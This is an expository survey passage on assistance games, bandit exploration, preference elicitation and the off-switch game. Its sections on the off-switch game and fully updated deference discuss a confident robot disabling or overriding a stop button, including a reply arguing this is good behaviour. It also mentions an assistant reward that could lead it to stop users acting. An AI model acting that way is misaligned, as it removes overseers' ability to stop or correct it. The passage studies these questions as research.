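An assistant that estimates the value of information only one step ahead would never serve B here. A single success would raise the probability that B is the good kind only to 0.43, which leaves A ahead, so the estimated value of the trial is zero. The assistant would therefore always serve A, at an average loss of 0.05 an evening. This is the earlier problem of clues that are useful only in combination. Information-directed sampling avoids it by giving value to a trial that reduces the uncertainty without resolving it.

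UCB and Thompson sampling also ignore options that can't be the best, even when trying one would reveal which option is. Russo and Van Roy give an example with $K$ options, one of which has a reward of 1 while the others have a reward of 0, plus an extra option whose reward is always a half or less. The exact size of that smaller reward identifies the winner. Both rules skip the extra option and try the others one at a time. Information-directed sampling tries the extra option first and can then choose the winner on the next round.

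A clarifying question that uses up a turn gives the user no help on that turn, and neither does holding back. If a designer simply adds questions to the list of arms for UCB or Thompson sampling, the assistant will never ask them. Information-directed sampling can ask questions. It could in principle hold back too, but it would choose a quick question over an evening without help if both revealed the same information, because the question has lower regret.

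It matters that the denominator counts only information about which option is best, as another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows. A shop may show a customer any selection from its range, and the customer picks their favourite item from that selection. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn anything. But a rule that seeks information about all the customer's tastes shows everything once, then removes the favourite to discover the second favourite, then removes that as well. The rule holds back the items the customer likes most, and the customer gains nothing from what it learns.

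Like UCB, information-directed sampling is meant for long horizons. Russo and Van Roy think it could be extended to discounted rewards but don't extend it, so it would still give the guest who leaves tomorrow B one time in three.

### Why some bad dinners are unavoidable

No rule can learn from trying alone without some disappointing dinners, and Lai and Robbins worked out the minimum in 1985. Suppose the best option succeeds at rate $y$ and a worse one at rate $x$, and every reward is 0 or 1. When the number of rounds $n$ is large, the assistant must expect to pick the worse option at least about $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ times, where

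$$\mathrm{kl} = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

Each of these picks adds $y-x$ to the expected regret, and if there are several worse options, their contributions add up. The quantity $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how quickly evidence can distinguish the two success rates. The bound covers every rule whose number of inferior choices grows more slowly than any power of $n$, whatever the success rates are. A rule that always serves A has no regret with users who prefer A, but it fails this condition with everyone else.

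Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares two users. The first enjoys A on 70% of evenings and B on 50%. The second enjoys A just as often but B slightly more than 70% of the time, so B is their better dish. After $m$ servings of B to the first user, the record typically fits that user about $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}}$ times as well as it fits the second. If the assistant gives up on B with the first user after only 90% of $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ servings, it would have a roughly $n^{-0.9}$ chance of wrongly doing the same with the second, and would then serve the wrong dish on nearly all $n$ evenings. That averages about $n^{0.1}$ wrong dinners, which eventually outgrows any logarithm. To avoid this, the assistant has to keep serving B to the first user as well.

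For rates of 0.7 and 0.5, $\mathrm{kl}$ is 0.087. Over 1,000 dinners, the formula gives about 79 servings of the worse dish, or 16 fewer enjoyable dinners than if the assistant had known the better dish from the start. Each doubling of the horizon adds only about 8 more servings. But the bound holds only in the limit of many dinners, and for 30 dinners the formula gives an impossible 39 servings of the worse dish. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) explains that the bound also becomes meaningless when two options are nearly equal, although choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

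Good rules come close to the minimum regret in the long run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the regret of UCB also grows only logarithmically, and they report the same for Thompson sampling. Their simplest bound is loose, though. With $\alpha = 4$ and these two dishes, it limits the regret over 1,000 dinners to about 278, while serving the worse dish every time would give a regret of only 200. The regret of KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, comes arbitrarily close to the lower bound's leading term.

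An assistant that can learn a user's tastes only by trying options will therefore make some poor suggestions. The bound doesn't apply to an assistant with other sources of information. If the user can say "I'm usually happier with A", the assistant may not need to serve B at all.

### Comparisons and questions

People often find it easier to say which of two dinners they preferred than to score either one. Duelling bandit methods learn from such comparisons. In each round, the assistant offers two options and observes only which one the person picks. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2012) uses search engines as a motivating example, since they can mix the results of two ranking methods in one list and see which method's results visitors click.

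Regret in dueling bandits counts both options in each comparison. An option's regret is the amount by which the best option's chance of beating it exceeds one half. If the best dish beats B 70% of the time and C 60% of the time, a duel between B and C adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A duel adds no regret only when it compares the best dish with itself, and the assistant learns nothing from that. Here too the lowest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A milder measure counts only the better of the two options, which suits an assistant that shows two drafts and lets the user keep one. The method needs an option that beats all the others, but some people have no such favourite because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

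*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses a POMDP to model a system that can either ask another question or make a recommendation. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. A question is useful only if it leads to a better recommendation. Standard POMDP methods can't solve the problem because utility functions vary continuously, so Boutilier approximated the system's belief about them with simpler distributions.

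*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to ask fewer questions when a robot has to learn a whole course of action. In its introductory example, a robot has four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best, and both reach the cherry but not the pear, so the robot has to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method for learning the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

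Their method, IDRL, finds such questions by first drawing several plausible reward functions from its belief, as Thompson sampling does, and working out the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the question that will reveal most about that difference. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, IDRL's policy had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for ordinary information gain. IDRL didn't necessarily learn a more accurate reward function. It also took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, and did worse than random questions in a few other simulated tasks.

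A program answered all those questions, but real people find some questions hard, and a method that ignores this may choose the hardest ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate and considers any speed up to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. The paper also proves that volume removal, a popular criterion for choosing questions, is at its maximum when the two options are identical.

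Information gain avoids this if the robot has a model of how people make mistakes. The gain from a question equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that the user would have when giving it:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\,[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)],$$

where $\omega$ stands for the user's preferences. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give without hesitation. Across four simulated tasks, volume removal led to between 5.1 and 6.0 wrong answers per simulated user, and information gain to between 2.8 and 3.5. Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people answer questions about two of the simulations and 12 about a real robot. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour that resulted. Volume removal is a much weaker competitor, though, than the decision-focused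 methods of Ellis and colleagues or IDRL.

When each question carries a penalty, Bıyık and colleagues subtract it from the question's information gain and stop asking once no question has a positive result. They prove that this is the best time to stop. Looking one question ahead is enough because information gain has diminishing returns, so if no single question gains more than its penalty, no series of questions does. But the proof only covers information gain minus penalties, measured in bits. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth, and a bit about plate colours counts as much as a bit about dinner.

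Prices also affect the best order in which to look. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a problem called Pandora's box, in which the chooser pays to open boxes and finally keeps one prize. Suppose the chooser already has a prize of 10 and can open either of two closed boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the chooser could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But when both can be opened, starting with the first and opening the second only if the first is empty has an expected value of 11.3 after costs, while the opposite order has an expected value of 11.4. A box's Gittins index is the sure prize that would leave the chooser indifferent to opening it. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so it correctly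 ranks the second box first.

An assistant can also choose the form of its question. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a simulated robot learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot can ask for approval of an action, a ranking of two actions, a correction or a demonstration. Each format requires some effort from the person and has some probability of getting a response. The robot picks a format using a score that includes a UCB-style bonus for formats it has seldom used. This did as well as or better than the alternatives in four simulated settings. Corrections were the most effective single format, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. The method relies on known effort levels and response rates and on every answer being correct, so it still needs testing with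 real people.

### When a greedy assistant learns anyway

All these methods accept some loss to learn. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show that this loss is sometimes unnecessary. They study contextual bandits, in which the assistant sees a description $X$ of each person or situation before it chooses. Option $i$ gives an average reward of $X^\top\beta_i$, and the assistant has to learn the weights $\beta_i$.

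In a canteen that serves soup or salad, a greedy assistant gives each customer the dish it expects them to prefer. As the weather changes and different people come in, it ends up serving both dishes to many kinds of customer. It corrects its estimates from their reactions, without having to serve anyone a dish it believes is worse for them.

The result depends on a condition called covariate diversity. For every direction $u$, the smallest eigenvalue of

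$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]$$

must be at least some fixed positive number. In other words, however wrong the current estimates are, the people who get a given dish must still differ in every respect that affects how much they like it. With two options, this condition and some standard assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the regret of the greedy rule grows only logarithmically, which is the best possible rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for average regret when the data are diverse enough.

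The condition fails if the description includes a constant term, which represents how much people like soup whatever the circumstances, because taking $u$ to be minus that term leaves no customers in the average. After a bad start, a greedy assistant could then stop serving soup altogether. For one user with a steady taste, the description contains only the constant term, so the problem reduces to the ordinary bandit, where greedy rules get stuck. The argument against deliberate exploration is therefore much stronger for a service with many varied users than for a personal assistant choosing between the same two dishes every night.

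Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise called Greedy-First, which begins greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving at the proper rate, and starts exploring only if they are not. As evidence that exploration will often be unnecessary, they cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. This result is a good reason to try the greedy rule first, though datasets can't show how live users respond to what a system chooses for them.

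Live tests can easily miss the benefits of exploration. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a short-video platform with billions of users. They note that ordinary A/B tests often find a neutral or even negative effect on engagement, because users in the test see less promising videos straight away, while the benefit comes later, when new videos have found an audience and the platform has more good material to recommend. Using experiments designed to measure this later benefit, they found that exploration improved people's experience in the long run. Much of the benefit goes to users other than those who saw the weaker recommendations. An assistant with a single user has to make up for its exploration by serving that same person better later.

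### When the user's actions are signals too

So far the user has only reacted or answered. In a repeated assistance game, the user also acts, and each action both earns reward and gives the assistant information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which the user wants something different each round and acts before the assistant responds. There is no lasting taste to discover, so the pair has to learn a code instead, for example that putting the rice on means the user wants B tonight.

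One approach treats the assistant's policy as a menu with one response for each thing the user might do. Each time, the user picks the entry that suits them best. Adding an entry helps less the longer the menu already is. These diminishing returns make an efficient algorithm possible, and they also explain why the most such an algorithm can guarantee is $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

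The shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the user and assistant agree beforehand on a map from sequences of user actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to the square root of $T$, and halving the average takes only 4 times as many rounds. The map lets the user signal a change of plan through a coded series of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover the new plan by trial and error.

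These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be weak. If the best pair would earn 10 every evening, 63% of that is 6.3, which is less than the 7 an assistant earns by always cooking A. The algorithm may do much better in practice.

The user's part is also demanding. The assistant needs only its list of actions and the reward after each round, and it can run a separate standard learning algorithm for each thing the user might do. The user has to compute a good joint plan from everything they have wanted so far, follow it, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Few people would plan their cooking this way, and fewer would use several evenings' cooking to send a coded message. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair can reach the square-root rate without first agreeing on a code. They also leave for later work long interactions in which the user wants the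 same thing throughout, as the flatmate with a settled taste does.

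## Would an ideal assistant ever hold back on purpose?

As in the dinner example, an ideal assistant would hold back on purpose only if the user's unaided behaviour revealed something useful that helping, asking and accepting correction would reveal less well. The POMDP model extends this condition to other tasks. At belief $b$, an option $a$ is worth

$$Q(b,a) = r(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b_a)],$$

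where $r(b,a)$ is the reward expected now, $b_a$ is the belief after the assistant sees how the user responds to $a$, and $V$ is the expected reward from then on. Writing $h$ for holding back, it beats a helpful act $a$ only if

$$\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[V(b_h)] - \mathbb{E}[V(b_a)]\right) > r(b,a) - r(b,h).$$

The right-hand side is the help that the user goes without. The left-hand side is the later benefit of having watched the user act alone instead of watching them respond to help. For a fixed model of the user, extra information never lowers the average of $V$, because the assistant can ignore it. If the response to help reveals everything that unaided behaviour would have revealed, and the kitchen ends up in the same state either way, then the left-hand side can't be positive, and holding back is worse than helping at every horizon.

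Helping can hide information about what the user wants, though. In the earlier example, the user needs rice to begin dish B but can begin dish A with either rice or onions. The assistant may hand over one ingredient, and the user accepts anything that suits the dish they want.

| Assistant's first move | Chance that it helps | Information about the dish (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back and watch | 0 | 0.23 |
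| Hand over the rice | 1 | 0 |
| Hand over the onions | 0.7 | 0.88 |

The assistant learns nothing from offering the rice, because everyone accepts it, and it would learn more by holding back. But only a user who wants A accepts the onions, so offering them reveals whether the user wants A and also helps seven times in ten. Even if the assistant couldn't reach the onions, watching wouldn't improve tonight's dinner, because A would remain the best guess whichever ingredient the user picked up.

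When one kind of help hides what the user wants, the assistant should look for another kind before it stops helping. Holding back is easier to justify with a guest who eats whatever the assistant serves and praises any dish it asks about, all out of politeness, because neither response shows what the guest wants.

### A user who knows someone is watching

The calculation above assumes the user behaves the same whether or not anyone is learning from them. In their work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how a user should act when they know that a robot is watching and will take over later. They split the game into a learning phase, in which the user can show the robot something, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Nobody corrects the robot in the second phase, so its best policy there is to act as if its average estimate of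 the user's preferences were correct.

The staples-and-paperclips example has this form. If the user makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 92 times the value of a paperclip. If the user makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The user should therefore make one of each whenever a paperclip's value lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A user who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, teaching raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

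The benefit was clearer in their experiment. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward in each square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 landmarks. One version of the person simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2,$$

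where $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see on average from someone with preferences $\theta$, and $\eta$ is the weight on teaching.

In an example with two good areas, the person who ignored the robot went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teacher visited both areas. Over 500 random sets of preferences, robots that had watched the teacher had significantly lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward. These robots did best when they expected the person to be fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the person's path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many preferences that share the same best path.

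No people took part, so the experiment measures the value of teaching but not how well people teach. It also doesn't show that the robot was right to hold back, because the robot had no choice. It couldn't help in the first half, and nobody could correct it in the second. A user can also teach an assistant while it is working.

### Several users who want different things

A lone user has no reason to mislead an assistant that shares their goal. Several users do, because each would like the assistant to favor their own preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people and then acts for the whole group.

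In one simulation, two people each showed the robot a path across a grid, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both paths. When the two had similar tastes, the second person did best by showing the path they really liked. When the first person wanted something that the second had no interest in, the second person could do better by exaggerating. The robot in effect averaged the two paths, so an exaggerated path moved the average closer to what the second person wanted.

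Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1973 theorem by Gibbard to show how general the problem is. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, a deterministic rule under which nobody needs to predict what the others will do must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

Making people live with their choices weakens the incentive to mislead. Imagine flatmates who take turns choosing dinner, with $T$ turns each. Afterwards the assistant chooses once, and picks the dish that is the most frequent choice of the largest number of flatmates. To pass off another dish as their favourite, a flatmate has to choose it on about half of their turns or more, and each time they lose at least $\varepsilon$, the gap between their best and second-best dish. The most they can gain from the final dinner is $C$, the value of their favourite. Misleading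 the assistant therefore can't pay if

$$T > \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the favourite is worth 10 and the runner-up 9, each flatmate needs more than 20 turns, and the number grows in proportion to how long the assistant chooses for. This supports letting people act first, because they lose nothing by answering a question falsely. The sacrifice is very large, however, and the assistant needn't be idle in the meantime. The flatmates have to eat what they choose, but the assistant can still cook it. In Fickinger and colleagues' version, people steer the robot while it does the work.

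Watching what people choose can still miss the best option for the group. Suppose three flatmates have three different favourites, and all of them like dish D almost as much. Even if they always choose honestly and without error, the assistant will never see anyone choose D. An assistant that learns this way incurs no regret after the learning phase if it has a single user who chooses without error, but with several users its regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

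To solve this, Fickinger and colleagues designed a rule under which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so people have to work down their lists. This resembles the shop that hid its customers' favourite items and learned nothing of use to them, except that here people's second choices can change the decision. Of the arrangements discussed so far, this is the clearest case of an assistant that withholds something on purpose for a good reason. In the worst case, the rule still falls short of the best possible total for the group by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{M\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of options.

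### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a milder form of restraint, in which a robot pauses so that a person can stop it. The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, which earns $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also announce the plan and wait. The person then lets it proceed if $U$ is positive and switches it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting earns $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from deferring to the person is

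$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Suppose the plan's value $U$ is +4 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 - 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the person stops every bad plan. The gain from waiting is therefore 2. It can never be negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0.

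This gain is the value of a perfect answer to the question "Is this plan good for you?" In the game, pausing to get the answer doesn't lower the payoff. If it lowered the payoff by more than 2, the robot should go ahead without the answer.

Deferring in this sense differs from holding back because the robot offers help it is ready to give, and the person only has to say yes or no. The result supports asking permission before an uncertain act, but it doesn't support leaving the person to do the job alone.

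The person's decision also has to depend on $U$. If the button were pressed at random, waiting would earn $U$ some of the time and 0 the rest, so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

Real people judge plans imperfectly, but better than chance. Suppose the person decides wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, and the robot assigns probability $p$ to the plan being good. Compared with acting at once, deferring loses an average of $4pe$ from good plans that the person stops and saves an average of $5(1-p)(1-e)$ from bad ones.

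| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Gain from deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

As the robot grows more certain, it expects to gain less from the person's judgment, and it tolerates fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

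$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the plan proceed, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgment, and the second is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. If the robot is certain of $U$, the variance is zero and only the loss remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

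Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach similar results when the robot first learns from the person's expressed preferences. A robot that serves a fully rational person always stays under supervision. If the person sometimes errs, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that some apparent errors come from how designers collect preferences. A person forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently the next time, and the robot may mistake this for poor judgment and defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which presents the same core results, notes that these results assume the person and the robot both know the robot's initial beliefs, which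 is unlikely in practice.

### Fully updated deference

The table also illustrates an objection to relying on uncertainty to keep a robot under control. Every answer and correction moves the robot further down the table. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing by letting them stop it, even if they still want to. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

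Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For instance, if old shopping records raised its confidence from 0.6 to 0.99, it would prefer to override anyone who made mistakes more than 1.2% of the time.

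One reply is that this is how a good assistant should behave. If the robot really knows that a plan is good, a mistaken press of the button only does harm. The robot may also stay uncertain for longer than the objection suggests, because $U$ depends on facts as well as tastes. A robot may know exactly how much its user loves fish without knowing that tonight's guest is allergic to it, which the user might know.

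That reply fails if the robot is certain and wrong. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can go on choosing badly indefinitely. For example, a robot whose model leaves out allergies can't be uncertain about them. More data will make such a robot more confident but won't correct its mistake.

A designer could make the robot permanently less certain than the evidence warrants. This gives it more reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

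Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers task value only to break ties, so no amount of task value can justify ignoring the instruction. This answers the objection more directly, but it abandons the idea that obedience follows from uncertainty. The designer has to build in the priority, which Benavoli and colleagues say would be hard for a robot to learn from preference data.

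The objection is mostly harmless when the assistant is learning what the user wants for dinner, because an assistant that knows what the user likes should stop asking. It is more serious for a stop button, which has to work after the learning is over, including when the assistant has learned the wrong thing.

### Why helping at once often works

Fern and colleagues proved that, in one class of problems, an assistant that makes no plans to learn still loses very little. Before each step, the assistant offers help with one action, such as a shortcut to a folder. If that action suits the user's goal, the user accepts and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, the user carries on as before, and the offer does no harm. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so regret is the number of offers the user refuses.

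Under the myopic rule, the assistant discards every goal that the user's behaviour has ruled out, then offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their original probabilities. Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain. If the offer suited at least half, the refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, so did the action the user took instead, because the assistant had picked the action that suited the most.

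After $n$ refusals, the remaining goals therefore have a total probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so $n$ can be at most $\log_2(1/P(g))$. Averaging over goals gives

$$\text{expected regret} \le \sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)} = H,$$

which is the entropy of the goals. With 16 equally likely folders, the user refuses at most 4 offers, however long the task is. For some problems of this kind, no assistant can expect fewer than half as many refusals, so careful planning could at best halve the number there. If the user has only one acceptable action at each step for any given goal, the myopic rule is optimal.

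The bound depends on strong assumptions. The user has to be competent without help, recognise and accept every useful offer, and lose nothing from a useless one. The last assumption is reasonable for a suggested shortcut, which the user can ignore, but not for an assistant that cooks the wrong dinner. Fern and colleagues have no such guarantee for their general model, where a bad action can do damage and a confused user may reveal little. They still expect short-sighted help to work well in many practical cases, because people's first few actions often reveal what they want. Looking further ahead improved their assistants only slightly and took much more computation.

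If the user can make suggestions, the assistant may not need to explore at all. Fickinger and colleagues cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which a person suggests an option in each round and the robot chooses one. As long as the person suggests the best option more often than any other, a robot that follows the most frequent suggestion has finite total regret, whereas regret in an ordinary bandit problem keeps growing.

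Like the assistant in the simulated kitchen, some robots that share control with a person plan as if all doubt about the goal will vanish one step later. Javdani and colleagues used this approach in 2015 for a robot arm that a person steers towards an object, while the robot infers which object they want and helps. The robot picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q^{O}(s,a;\theta),$$

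where $Q^{O}(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the robot will know the goal $\theta$ from the next step on. If two cups stand on the same shelf, the arm can start moving towards the shelf straight away. A robot that plans this way will never hold back to learn, but it will never interrupt the person with a question either.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this assumption as optimistic in general, but they identify games in which it is exactly right. Their method starts with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that interprets that person literally. It then models a second person who anticipates the first robot, and a second robot that interprets the second person. The real robot behaves like the second robot. The method is exact only if each goal has its own best signals that the person would not use for any other goal, and sending a signal does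 not reduce the reward.

In their block-building task, one shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. As with the onions and the rice, a person who wants the second shape loses nothing by placing the top block first, so a person who starts with a side block must want the first shape. After this first move, the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The person moves first in each step anyway, so the robot doesn't have to withhold any help.

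It is unclear how well this would work with real users, because the example has only two shapes and a simulated person. When the first shape seems unlikely at the start, the simulated person prefers one opening move to the other only because the literal robot occasionally makes mistakes. As those mistakes become rarer, the difference between the moves shrinks exponentially, and only an extremely precise reasoner would act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also compare the resulting code to a Schelling focal point, a choice that people converge on because it stands out. That seems a more realistic way for a person to arrive at the code.

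### What trained assistants learn to do

Another way to test whether holding back helps is to reward an assistant for the team's results and see what it learns to do. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of software agents to collect objects on a small grid. Only the agent playing the user was told which of two kinds of object to collect. The right kind earned the pair 1 point, the wrong kind lost them 1, and each game lasted ten steps.

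When each move by the user reduced the score by 0.4, the user learned to move very little, and the assistant learned to interpret both when the user moved and when it stayed still. Together they scored 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a user alone and 4.0 for a pair whose assistant knew the target. The assistant collected nearly all the points and needed only a small signal from the user, because the two had trained together.

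In another experiment, the agents could see only neighbouring squares. The assistant followed the user until the user's actions revealed the target, then left to collect objects on its own. The assistant was actively seeking information and gave up very little by following, although this looks like holding back. If both kinds of object are equally likely to be the target, picking one up by guesswork yields no reward on average.

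In a third experiment, the assistant came to ask a form of question by moving into the user's view when it didn't know whether the user wanted an object. The user then went to look at the object and stepped closer only if the assistant should collect it.

Ten people then took the user's place in a fruit-collecting version of the game, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the games, the assistant settled on the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people averaged 4.7 with its help, about as well as the agents that had trained together. Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the assistant adapting too closely to its training partner. In these games, understanding human signals better would have helped more than waiting longer.

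AssistanceZero, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built for Minecraft, had a much harder problem because it had to infer a whole house. It uses a neural network to predict what the house will look like and what the user will do next. During training, it also searches through possible sequences of future actions before acting, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The table shows the results of 1,000 games with a simulated user and houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

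| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | User's building actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 200 |
| PPO | 71.6% | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO, best tuned version | 74.1% | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 27.0% | 158 |

In a second simulation with a more realistic user, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the user's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert built about 3% of it.

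Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three different assistants, in random order and without knowing which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, versus 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

The behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues highlight suggests that AssistanceZero learns while it works. It digs out the foundation once the user has outlined it, which requires little knowledge of the finished house. It finishes a roof while the user builds something else. In one case, it built the walls too high, saw the user break a single extra block, and removed the rest itself. It learned the correct height of every wall from that one action.

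The idle PPO assistant shows why inaction alone is poor evidence of deliberate learning. It stopped building because its early mistakes reduced its reward. That reward also included the results of the user's actions, so it was hard to learn from it which of the assistant's own actions had helped. An assistant that was holding back to learn would eventually have used what it learned, but this one stayed idle.

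Rewarding PPO only for its own actions made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may try to stop the user from acting so that it can do the work itself. Another of their assistants was nearly idle for a different reason. It had learned to predict the user's next action and acted only when it was confident, so it built about 2% of the house.

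AssistanceZero did draw on unaided behaviour for its simulated users. To build them, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half with a human helper and half without. A model trained on both kinds of session predicted people's actions better than one trained on either kind alone, even when predicting people building by themselves. The recordings were made before the assistant had any users, so no user had to go without help to provide them.

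## What if people are still finding out what they like?

A user who has never eaten dish B can't say whether they like it. Watching them cook alone won't show this either, because they will probably cook what they already know. Asking and holding back both work best when the user already has a preference. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how to help someone who is still forming one.

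Their model is a bandit with two players. Each evening the user asks for a dish, based on what they have eaten so far and whether they enjoyed it. The assistant serves that dish or a different one. The user eats it and finds out whether they enjoy it, but the assistant sees only the requests and the dishes it served. In symbols, the user's request $h_t$ depends on $(a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, where $a$ is the dish served and $r$ the enjoyment, while the assistant's choice $a_t$ depends on $(h_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, h_t)$. Both want to maximize the user's total enjoyment.

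In the earlier assistance games, even the repeated one of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the user always knows what they want. Here the assistant must track two hidden things: how good the dishes are for this user and what the user currently thinks of them.

### Getting stuck together

Serving the most frequent request works well, as in the previous section, when users know their tastes and merely slip now and then. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret then stays below

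$$\sum_{i \ne *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

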